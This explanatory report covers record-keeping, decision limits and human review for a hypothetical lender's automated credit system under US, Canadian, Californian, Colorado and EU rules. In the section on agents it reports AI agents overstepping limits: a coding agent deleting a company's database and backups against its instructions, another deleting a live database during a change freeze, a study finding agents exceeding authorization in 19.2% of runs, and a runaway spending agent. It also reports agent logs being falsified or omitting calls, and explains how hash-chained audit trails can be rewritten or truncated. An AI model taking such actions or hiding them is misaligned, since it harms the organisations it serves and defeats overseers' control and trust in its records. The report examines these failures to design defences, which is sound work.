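On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the danger of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance, SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, jointly with the other two agencies. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

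The new guidance has a two-sentence passage on documentation, which says that adequate documentation helps banks manage model risk, for example by keeping operations running and by tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions. The 2011 guidance called for enough detail that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions. A bank could test that by giving the file to a colleague from another team. The new passage contains no comparable test, although other parts of the guidance describe documenting a model's design during validation and recording any adjustments to a supplier's model.

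The guidance is also explicitly non-binding, and a bank that departs from it will not face "supervisory criticism" for doing so. According to a footnote, however, regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, the agencies write, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender were a large US bank, the guidance would cover its scoring model but not the language model that supplies the income figures, where the fault lay on the Tuesday when the prompt change pushed up declines. The bank still couldn't ignore the language model, because the guidance counts the quality of a model's inputs as part of that model's risk and expects banks to choose suitable controls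 for tools it doesn't cover. The agencies also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

In Canada, by contrast, Guideline E-23 expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The country's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. Federally regulated banks and insurers are to keep an inventory of their models and document them from development to retirement, in more detail where the risk is greater. Like SR 26-2, the guideline deals with risk to the institution and gives declined applicants no right to an explanation.

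### California

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules received final state approval in September 2025. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas including lending, housing and employment. A business must tell people before using such technology and, with exceptions, let them opt out. If a person asks, the business must explain the system's logic, the outcome for that person and how the business used the output. Businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

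California's test for human involvement is close to Colorado's definition of meaningful review, but it serves a different purpose. California's rules don't apply if someone who can interpret the output and change the decision is really involved in making it, but Colorado's law still covers a refusal that the score influenced, even if a person made it.

The rules also require risk assessments for several kinds of data processing, including automated decisions of this sort. The business must keep each assessment for five years or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer. But California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs financial privacy. This exemption covers most of what a consumer lender collects from applicants, so the lender is more likely to come under these rules as an employer than as a lender.

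### Whether the duties should be lighter

European legislators postponed the high-risk duties because the practical means of following them were not ready. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they say that late technical standards and late national arrangements made the burden heavier than expected. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also describes the changes as part of the Commission's wider push for competitiveness. Wang and Groth's interviews suggest that the burden is real. A company that writes its technical file before the format is settled may have to rewrite it.

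The US agencies argue instead that banks and their models vary too much for one set of practices. For example, a control that suits a bank with hundreds of models may waste time at a bank with five.

The Commission weakened the case for waiting when it reminded member states, in the same December 2025 presentation, that the standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. During the 16-month delay, the lender would automatically decline 24,000 applications with no duty under the AI Act to log any of them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that companies tend to avoid writing down dangers unless rules require it. If so, non-binding guidance will also produce the fewest records from the companies with the most to hide. The exemption for older systems gives companies a reason to keep an old model when a new one would be more accurate.

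Delay is much easier to justify for documentation than for logs. A company can write a description of its model late, or rewrite it when the standards arrive, but it can't go back and record which prompt was live on a given day. Storing a version number, a score and a cut-off for each decision is easy, and future standards are unlikely to make those facts useless. Simplified forms for small companies also seem reasonable, as long as they cover the same facts in fewer pages.

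| Regime | Record | Retention period | Explanation duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, providers | Technical documentation, quality management files, declaration of compliance | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | None to the applicant | Dec 2, 2027 (stand-alone); Aug 2, 2028 (in products) |
| EU AI Act, providers and deployers | Automatic logs | At least 6 months; financial institutions follow financial-services rules | None from the logs themselves | Same dates |
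| EU AI Act, Article 86 | None specified | None specified | Deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision on request | Aug 2, 2026 formally; probably no effect before Dec 2, 2027 |
| Colorado, developers | System documentation, version identifiers, changelogs, update notices | 3 years from creation of the record | Documentation to deployers, not applicants | Jan 1, 2027 |
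| Colorado, deployers | Records that demonstrate compliance | 3 years from the decision | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Jan 1, 2027 |
| US SR 26-2 (non-binding) | "Adequate documentation" | None | None | Apr 17, 2026 |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Model inventory and documentation | No single fixed period | None to the applicant | May 1, 2027 |
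| California privacy rules | Risk assessments | 5 years, or as long as the processing continues if longer | Notice before use; logic and outcome on request | Jan 1, 2027 for existing automated decisions |

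## Setting limits on what the system may decide

The laws on records and explanations mostly leave the lender to choose its own cut-offs. The lender also has to decide what else the system may do, who can change the limits and when to switch the system off. The document recording these decisions is good enough if an employee who has never worked with the system can use it to tell whether the system had the authority to make any past decision.

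### Writing the boundary down

For the hypothetical lender, one page might be enough.

| Part | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Personal loans to individuals; no business loans |
| Automatic decisions | Approve if p is below 0.046; decline if p is above 0.20 |
| Cases for a person | p from 0.046 to 0.20; any loan above $15,000; any application where the language model can't read a bank statement or two documents show different incomes |
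| Forbidden actions | The language model may not change p, a cut-off or an outcome |
| Changes | The credit committee approves any change to a cut-off, a model or a prompt that affects p, after hearing from compliance |
| Suspension | Automatic declines stop if there are more than 430 in five working days; any duty manager in operations may stop them sooner |

The $15,000 limit is easy to check. A rule such as "refer complex cases to a person" would be useless here, because nobody could establish afterwards whether a case was complex. The limit also follows the advice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends combining three kinds of human oversight according to the stakes, with individual review above a set value or for vulnerable people. People in the loop approve each decision, people on the loop monitor and handle exceptions, and people over the loop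 set objectives and review overall results.

The suspension limit of 430 automatic declines in five working days is based on the normal rate, at which the lender expects 375. If the mix of applicants stays the same, chance alone would push the total above 430 in about one week in a thousand. In the earlier example, a prompt change on a Tuesday raised daily declines from 75 to 95. The five-day total would pass the limit on Thursday, when it reached about 435. A lower limit would catch the fault sooner but would also stop a system that is working correctly more often.

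The document should also provide for the extra work when automatic declines stop, since reviewers will then get at least 200 cases a day instead of 125. Applicants may have to wait, but that is better than staff switching automatic declines back on before anyone has found the fault.

The lender should let many people stop the system but only a few extend its powers. A manager who suspends it unnecessarily wastes some staff time, but an employee who wrongly raises the lower cut-off could commit the lender to hundreds of bad loans before the first borrower misses a payment.

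### Where 0.046 and 0.20 come from

The lender chose its cut-offs by comparing what it expects to earn from approving, reviewing or refusing an applicant. A good loan earns $600 and a default loses $5,400. A review costs $60 in staff time, and reviewers approve 80% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would default. For an applicant with default probability p, the expected values in dollars are:

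- Automatic approval: 600(1 − p) − 5,400p = 600 − 6,000p
- Review: 0.8 × 600(1 − p) − 0.3 × 5,400p − 60 = 420 − 2,100p
- Refusal: 0

Approval and review are worth the same when 600 − 6,000p = 420 − 2,100p, which gives p = 180/3,900, or about 0.046. Review and refusal are worth the same when 420 − 2,100p = 0, so p = 0.20. Between these values, review is the best choice.

| p | Automatic approval | Review | Refusal |
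|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $480 | $378 | $0 |
| 0.10 | $0 | $210 | $0 |
| 0.24 | −$840 | −$84 | $0 |

Without reviewers, the lender would use a single cut-off at 0.10, where an automatic approval breaks even. Reviewers are most useful around that point because the score is the weakest guide to the decision there. A review at p = 0.10 is worth $540 times the gap between the reviewers' approval rates for good and bad applicants, minus the review's $60 cost. The gap here is 50 percentage points, so a review is worth $210. If the gap fell below about 11 points, the lender would do better without reviewers.

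If the reviewers are weaker than the lender thinks and approve 70% of good applicants and 50% of bad ones, a review is worth 360 − 3,120p dollars. The range in which review is the best choice narrows to p between 0.083 and 0.115. If the lender still sent them every application with p from 0.046 to 0.20, it would lose an average of $233 per review at p = 0.19, whereas refusing those applications would cost nothing.

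The lender therefore has to measure the 80% and the 30%. It can have reviewers assess old applications with known outcomes, without telling them what those outcomes were. But all of those applicants got loans, so the results may not apply to riskier people whom the lender would have refused.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about 24 of every 100 applicants with p = 0.24 default. If the true rate for those applicants is 15%, a review is worth $105 on average, and the lender loses money by refusing them automatically. Below the lower cut-off, if applicants with p = 0.04 actually default 8% of the time, automatic approval is worth $120 and review is worth $252. The model may be accurate on average and still be wrong near a cut-off, so the lender should check those ranges separately.

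This is hard above 0.20 because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve a few of them at random to find out. But fifty such loans at p = 0.24 would lose about $42,000 on average, and the lender still couldn't reliably tell a default rate of 24% from one of 15%.

The band also depends on loan size. If a loan is twice as large, and both the profit and the loss double, the review still costs $60, so the band widens to between 0.038 and 0.214.

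The calculation also values a refusal at zero, which is true only for the lender. Of 100 applicants with p = 0.24, reviewers would approve 61 of the 76 who would repay and 7 of the 24 who would default. The lender would lose $8,400 on those 100 reviews, or about $138 for each borrower who repaid. Someone who needs a car to get to work might well value the loan at more than that, though the seven who defaulted would probably be worse off.

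*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) is stricter about bank lending. It rates the risk as high and recommends that a loan officer or risk manager have final authority over decisions, not only over unusual cases. Reviewing the other 7,500 applications individually would cost the lender another $450,000 a month. If 2% of the 6,000 people now approved automatically would default, reviewers with the assumed error rates would also turn down almost 1,200 who would have repaid. The case for reviewing refusals is much stronger than for reviewing approvals.

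The most profitable cut-off may be illegal. Discrimination law applies regardless of profit, and EU data protection law restricts fully automated refusals.

### Agents that can act

Unlike a scoring model, which only produces a number, an agent can send messages, spend money and delete files. If its limits exist only in writing, it can still take actions they forbid, as happened at PocketOS. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

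*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. Gizmochina reports that the access token the agent found was created for a limited purpose, such as managing web domains, but effectively gave full control. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, and the latest usable copy elsewhere was about three months old.

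The agent could act against its instruction, so only the token limited what it could do. A token restricted to web domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided, and a separate backup would have made the deletion reversible. Fortune (2025) reports a similar incident in July 2025, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes.

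Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their instructions when nothing stops them. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of overreach and ran them 6,864 times, using four models in several configurations. Each task came with an "authorization contract" that listed the instruction, what counted as finishing, and specific actions outside the agent's authority. The agents took at least one of those actions in 19.2% of runs. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall. The rate in ordinary office work may be lower, since the tasks imitate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, but 19.2% is far too high for an organisation to rely on instructions alone.

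Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Asking may not be the cause, because agents that ask may be more careful anyway. The simulated user also refused every proposal that exceeded the agent's authority, which real people don't do.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. One of these was harmless: 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the figure is 32%, which includes approvals to permanently delete an old timesheet and read private messages.

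Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison between groups is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this second group later. Still, an "ask me" rule only postpones the decision, so an organisation would do better to settle most cases beforehand.

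The lender can use a calculation like the one for loans to decide which actions need approval. Let q be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of wrong actions that an approver stops, and r the cost of asking for approval. Asking is worthwhile when q × L × d is greater than r. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, asking costs $5, and approvers stop 60% of the wrong actions, roughly as in Yan's experiment. Asking is then worthwhile only if a wrong action costs more than about $8,300.

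Waiving a $40 fee falls well below that. Deleting a database worth $1 million is far above it, and because approvers miss 40% of wrong actions, each request would carry an expected loss of $400 even with approval. The lender should forbid it. Reversibility lowers L, so an action that staff can undo for $500 rarely needs approval. However, somebody has to test that it can be undone, because having backups did not ensure this at PocketOS.

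Spending limits have to cover the total as well as each action. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent at a financial-services company that kept trying to repair a corrupted value. It made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, costing about $50,000. Each call cost roughly $3, so a per-call limit would not have stopped it, but a limit of $500 an hour would have prevented 99% of the loss.

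*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent's boundary by the data it may use, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long its permission lasts. The PocketOS token was too broad in at least one of these respects, since it opened tools that managing domains doesn't require. Suppose the lender lets its language model handle some follow-up work. Its permissions might look like this:

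| Action | Limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing document | Automatic, at most twice per application | The messaging software counts requests |
| Waive a late fee | Automatic up to $50 each and $1,000 a day in total; a person decides beyond either limit | The payment software refuses larger amounts |
| Correct an applicant's recorded income | A person approves after seeing the bank statement | The change stays pending, and the old figure remains available |
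| Delete a record or change a cut-off | Forbidden | The agent's account has no permission to do it |

An agent's permissions should also end when its task does. An agent working on one loan application has no reason to keep access to that applicant's bank statements after the lender closes the case.

### What the law counts as human review

The Colorado General Assembly defines meaningful human review as review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations and the categories of inputs, but doesn't need to see source code or model weights. An employee who merely confirmed the scores of the 2,500 referred applicants would not meet this definition. At the lender, the primary evidence would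 include the bank statement itself, not just the language model's reading of it.

From January 2027, Colorado consumers can ask for such a review after an adverse outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act's definitions don't cover. The lender might argue that reviewing an applicant with p = 0.24 is unreasonable because it loses $84 on average by doing so. But it loses money on average by reviewing anyone with p above 0.20, so if that argument succeeded, the right wouldn't help anyone the lender refuses automatically. The attorney general's rules on consumers' rights could settle the question.

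The EU's AI Act focuses on what the system lets a person do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. A lender's reviewers could have all of this and still agree with every score. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a deployer that allows four minutes per case may cause over-reliance however well the provider designed the screen.

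Under EU data protection law, the issue is instead whether a person made the decision at all. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. It told her the score and the general method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose the factors and their weights. SCHUFA also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

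Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when a bank draws strongly on the score. The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, people would have no way to find out how the scoring worked. The agency that produced the score would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't have the information.

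The court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never objects. They are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. The person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An EU lender would need one of these three exceptions to cover its 1,500 automatic declines.

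It is less clear whether Article 22 covers the referred cases. The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it applies to a lender's own score only by analogy. On the figures assumed above, reviewers would approve about 78% of applicants at p = 0.046 and 70% at p = 0.20, so the score would be far from decisive. But if reviewers refused nearly everyone with a score above 0.15, those decisions might still fall under Article 22 even though a person reviewed them.

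### How often people follow bad advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the experiment closest to the lender's situation. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. One group worked alone, a second had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on this advice might lead them to discriminate. The two groups with advice followed it equally often, and oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

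The fairer system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode its advice in line with their own preferences. In interviews, they asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. However, they had only a short list of characteristics for each applicant, and nothing like a bank statement to check the advice against.

Medical studies can test accuracy more directly because the right answer is known. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval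 8.3 to 19.7). All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training didn't stop the errors from lowering scores. This is evidence against relying mainly on reviewers' awareness of the problem.

Some results are much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

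By contrast, in the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. The pathologists had also made their own estimate first, which may have made them less likely to follow wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it apparently made the resulting errors larger. The pathologists corrected 29 wrong judgments after good advice, so by this count the advice did slightly more harm than good.

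People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A lender with reviewers like that would refuse good applicants, which also costs money. The lender therefore can't take a single rate of over-reliance from the literature and apply it to its own staff.

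The design of the review step seems to affect whether people correct the system's errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The lender could show the relevant page of the bank statement next to the extracted income and let reviewers correct the figure in one step.

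*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, again used six cases with errors in three. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a coloured warning light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lender could similarly have a second model read each statement and flag disagreements, although this wouldn't help when both models made the same mistake.

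### Planting errors in the review queue

The lender can test how attentive its reviewers are by giving them cases with known errors. It takes 50 old applications, changes the extracted income so that it no longer matches the bank statement, and mixes them into a month's 2,500 referred cases. Reviewers know that such tests take place but not which cases are tests. The software must stop any decision on a test case from reaching an applicant. At $60 a review, the test costs $3,000.

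Suppose reviewers catch 20 of the 50 planted errors. That is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 54%, so the lender can be fairly confident that its reviewers miss at least 46% of such errors. The sample is too small to rank individual reviewers. If five people each saw ten planted errors and one caught four, that person's interval would run from about 17% to 69%. To estimate the overall rate to within five percentage points, the lender would need about 370 planted errors.

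The result applies only to the kind of error tested. Reviewers who catch a wrong income may still miss a forged statement. The lender should also count how often reviewers "correct" figures that were right, because someone who rejected every figure would catch all 50 errors. Planted errors should stay rare. If half of the figures were wrong, as half of ChatGPT's suggestions were in the two trials with physicians, reviewers might become more alert than on a normal day.

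The override rate is the share of cases in which reviewers change the system's output. Managers may prefer this measure because it is easy to calculate, but a low rate proves nothing on its own. In each situation below, reviewers changed 50 of 2,500 income figures, a rate of 2%.

| Wrong figures | Errors corrected | Correct figures changed | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 125 | 50 | 0 | 75 |
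| 250 | 10 | 40 | 240 |

The reviewers in the first row are perfect and those in the last are nearly useless. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates corrective overrides, where the AI was wrong, from detrimental ones, where it was right. The lender can tell them apart only if it knows the correct answer, which it does for planted cases but not for most others.

Agreement is equally hard to interpret because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI's advice when it matches their own view. The lender could hide the system's output in a sample of cases until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. It could then see how often reviewers change their minds, and in which direction.

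A catch rate of 40% would also cast doubt on the lender's cut-offs, which are based on reviewers approving 80% of good applicants and only 30% of bad ones. If tests on old loans showed rates of 70% and 50% instead, the lender would make the most profit in the short run by narrowing the review band and refusing more people automatically. But near p = 0.10, reviewers who achieved the original rates would be worth $162 more per case than the weaker ones, so the lender could spend a good deal on training, better screens and more time per case before automation became cheaper.

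## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

The boundary document states what the hypothetical lender's system may do. Staff need records made at the time to find out what it did in one applicant's case. Ojewale and colleagues divide this record-keeping into three layers. The capture layer records relevant events, the store layer keeps the records in order and protects them, and the use layer lets auditors search, check and export them. Capture deserves the most care, because the lender can improve its storage and search tools later.

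There is no finished standard for AI system logging to follow. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the international standard was still a final draft in September 2026, and its European counterpart was awaiting approval.

### Which events to capture

In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, small pieces of code called emitters, placed inside the tools engineers already use, record an event when, for example, a training run ends, a new version goes live or a setting changes. People enter approvals, waivers and formal statements through a short form. Every event has the same core fields: an event number, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, and two hashes that link it to the previous event.

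These core fields are enough to find everything that happened to a model. They don't include a case number, so the lender should also make the application number compulsory in order to find everything that happened to an applicant. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a shared identifier also shows investigators which records are missing. If a search for one application returns a score and a letter but no decision, something has gone wrong with the recording.

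| Event | Fields the lender needs besides the core ones |
|---|---|
| Change to a model, prompt, cut-off or letter template | Old and new version, full text or file, approval number |
| Approval | Who approved, on what authority, reason, scope, conditions, test results seen |
| Waiver | Rule waived, reason, who accepts the risk, expiry date |
| Language model request | Full input and output, settings, model version the supplier reports, supplier's request number |
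| Score | Every input value, scoring model version, p |
| Decision | Cut-offs in force, result of each referral rule, outcome |
| Human review | Reviewer, documents opened, first opinion, changes made, reason |
| Letter sent | Final text, delivery number |
| Access to the trail | Who read or exported what, and why |

Suppose the lender's policy requires a test on 1,000 old applications before any prompt change, and a manager waives the test for seven days to allow an urgent repair. If the waiver is in the same log as the prompt change, a daily search can find waivers that have expired without anyone running the test. Probably nobody will check whether the test was run if the waiver is in an email instead.

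Ojewale and colleagues also suggest adding industry-specific rules to the core fields, such as requiring an approval before any deployment. The lender could then search for prompt changes without an approval, and would have found the edit that raised its declines on a Tuesday. But the search works only if the system logged the edit. The software can also calculate a hash of the prompt it sends and store that hash with each request. A hash that matches no approved prompt reveals the change even if the engineer bypassed the normal release process.

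### One declined application

This is the complete trail for the applicant with p = 0.24. Each row is a separate event with the same application number.

| Time on March 3, 2027 | Event | What the trail contains |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Application received | Personal loan of $9,000; form and bank statement, each with its hash |
| 10:02:19 | Income extracted | Language model version, prompt 31, settings, supplier's request number, full output; income $2,850 a month |
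| 10:02:20 | Score calculated | Scoring model 4.2, all input values, p = 0.24, codes for the main reasons |
| 10:02:20 | Decision made | Upper cut-off 0.20 under approval 118; loan below $15,000; statement readable; incomes in both documents agree; automatic decline |
| 10:02:31 | Letter drafted | Letter prompt 12, reason codes supplied to the model, draft text |
| 10:02:32 | Letter checked | Filter version, changes to the draft, final text |
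| 10:05:40 | Letter sent | Posting firm's delivery number, hash of the final letter |

Approval 118 is an earlier event in which the credit committee approved the cut-offs after hearing from compliance. The trail also contains the approvals for both prompts and both models.

The decision event has to record the results of the three referral checks as well as p and the cut-off, because any one of the checks could have sent the case to a person regardless of the score. Without those results, nobody could show later that the system was allowed to decline this application by itself.

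The income figure is also worth recording where it passes from one model to the other, so that staff can check the score without running the language model again.

### A hash chain with three events

Most audit trails calculate their hashes with SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint and makes it practically impossible to find different data with the same fingerprint. We can show how a chain works with a much weaker rule, which multiplies the previous event's hash by 7, adds the new event's number, and keeps the last three digits. The first event has no predecessor, so the chain begins with an agreed value, here 100.

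Suppose the system declines another applicant by mistake, with p = 0.19. That case should have gone to a person.

| Event | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Application 412 arrives | 412 | 7 × 100 + 412 = 1,112 | 112 |
| 2. The score is 0.19 | 19 | 7 × 112 + 19 = 803 | 803 |
| 3. Automatic decline (code 2) | 2 | 7 × 803 + 2 = 5,623 | 623 |

An employee later changes the score to 0.24 so that the refusal looks correct. An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 7 × 112 + 24 = 808, but the file contains 803. The employee could replace 803 with 808, but then the third hash should be 658, the last three digits of 7 × 808 + 2 = 5,658, and the file contains 623. To hide one change, the employee has to replace every hash from that event onwards.

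### Changes that leave the chain valid

Someone who controls the whole file can do that. With 808 and 658 in place, the chain is consistent again, and nothing in the file shows that the score was ever 0.19. A month of the lender's decisions would produce about 70,000 events, and a computer could recalculate all their hashes in seconds.

Deleting the latest entries is even easier. If the employee removes the decline, the file ends at 803, which is the correct hash for the second event. Replaying the chain reveals a gap in the middle, unless someone has recalculated the later hashes, but it does not reveal entries missing from the end. As *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity checks for AI agents, says, "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". Ojewale and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a replay confirms that nobody has truncated the trail. Their checking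 program also reports how many events it examined, but that helps only an auditor who already knows how many there should be.

The last entries in a log can disappear even if nobody tampers with it. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) crashed the database of a service that decides whether AI agents may carry out actions. When the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk, five crashes lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, and every chain still passed its check. In the normal set-up, where the service waited until the record was on disk before answering, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs with 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault.

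The lender can likewise record each decision before acting on it. If the recording fails, the application waits. Shaw's service handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer on a laptop, while the lender would write about one event every eight seconds during working hours, so speed is not a good reason to act before recording. Where waiting could be dangerous, the software can act and save a local note that it did so without a recorded decision.

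Digital signatures prevent some tampering by tying each entry to the holder of a secret key. An employee who can edit the file but lacks the key can't alter an entry without invalidating its signature. That employee can still delete the latest entries, because the signatures on earlier ones remain valid, and anyone with the key can rewrite the file and sign it again. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes a partial remedy, a combined signature over the whole log. It also describes attacks on secure logs that exploit system crashes, which can leave gaps at the end of a log even without tampering.

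A simpler remedy is to deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with someone outside the lender's control, such as a timestamping service, which signs them together with the time. If the service holds "623, three entries", neither the shortened file nor the rewritten one will match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) periodically publishes a hash on a blockchain for the same purpose, but a blockchain isn't necessary. Entries added since the last deposit remain unprotected. At 500 applications a day and seven events each, that means up to 3,500 entries with a daily deposit, or about 440 with an hourly one.

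None of this reveals an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false when written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent falsify its own log. The software left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in 14 others, and the hash chain was valid in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

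Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the agent's software and compared the two. In their strictest test, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. Carefully reading the logs worked much less well. One AI model flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of clean ones, while human readers flagged 37% and 10%. Another model caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the clean logs.

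The lender already has other records to check the trail against. The firm that posts its letters keeps a delivery list, and the supplier of the language model counts the lender's requests in order to bill for them. If the firm delivered 1,503 automatic refusals in a month and the trail contains 1,500, someone has to explain the difference.

### Prompts, documents and tool calls

For a language model, the lender should store the full text of each prompt version, not just its name. OpenAI used to let customers keep reusable prompts on its servers and refer to them by identifier, but it set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for this feature and told customers to move the text into their own software. A customer who had logged only identifiers and didn't move the text in time could lose the evidence of which instructions the model was given.

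If the model looks up documents before it answers, the log should include the passages it received and their order. A link to the current lending policy isn't enough, because the lender may revise the policy next month. The log should also include the settings, the list of available tools, the full output and any later filtering. The lender can store reasoning that the model writes out, but storing it doesn't show that it is true.

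The log should also cover each tool call an agent makes, meaning each request to another program, and record the tool, the exact details of the request, the permission that covered it and the result. Permission and action need separate entries because an entry reading "allowed" does not prove that the action took place. In Shaw's tests, the service recorded 287 decisions that the client never received, and another 4,548 arrived after the client's two-second deadline. If the lender's agent waives a $40 late fee, the proof is the entry in the payment software.

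Who records an approval also matters. In an invented example by Zhao, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The company's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. The click is recorded only in a log written by the agent's own software, which doesn't show what the user thought they were approving. At the lender, an approval to correct someone's income should name the application, the old figure and the new one.

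Agent logs can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, without modifying it. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved log omitted tool calls the model had made. SWE-agent had rejected the replies containing those calls, for instance because a reply contained several calls at once, and saved neither the replies nor the rejections.

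### Why a replay can give a different answer

Staff can check the declined applicant's score by giving the stored inputs to the same version of the scoring model, which should return 0.24 again. The language model, however, may read a bank statement differently the second time, even with the same version, prompt and document.

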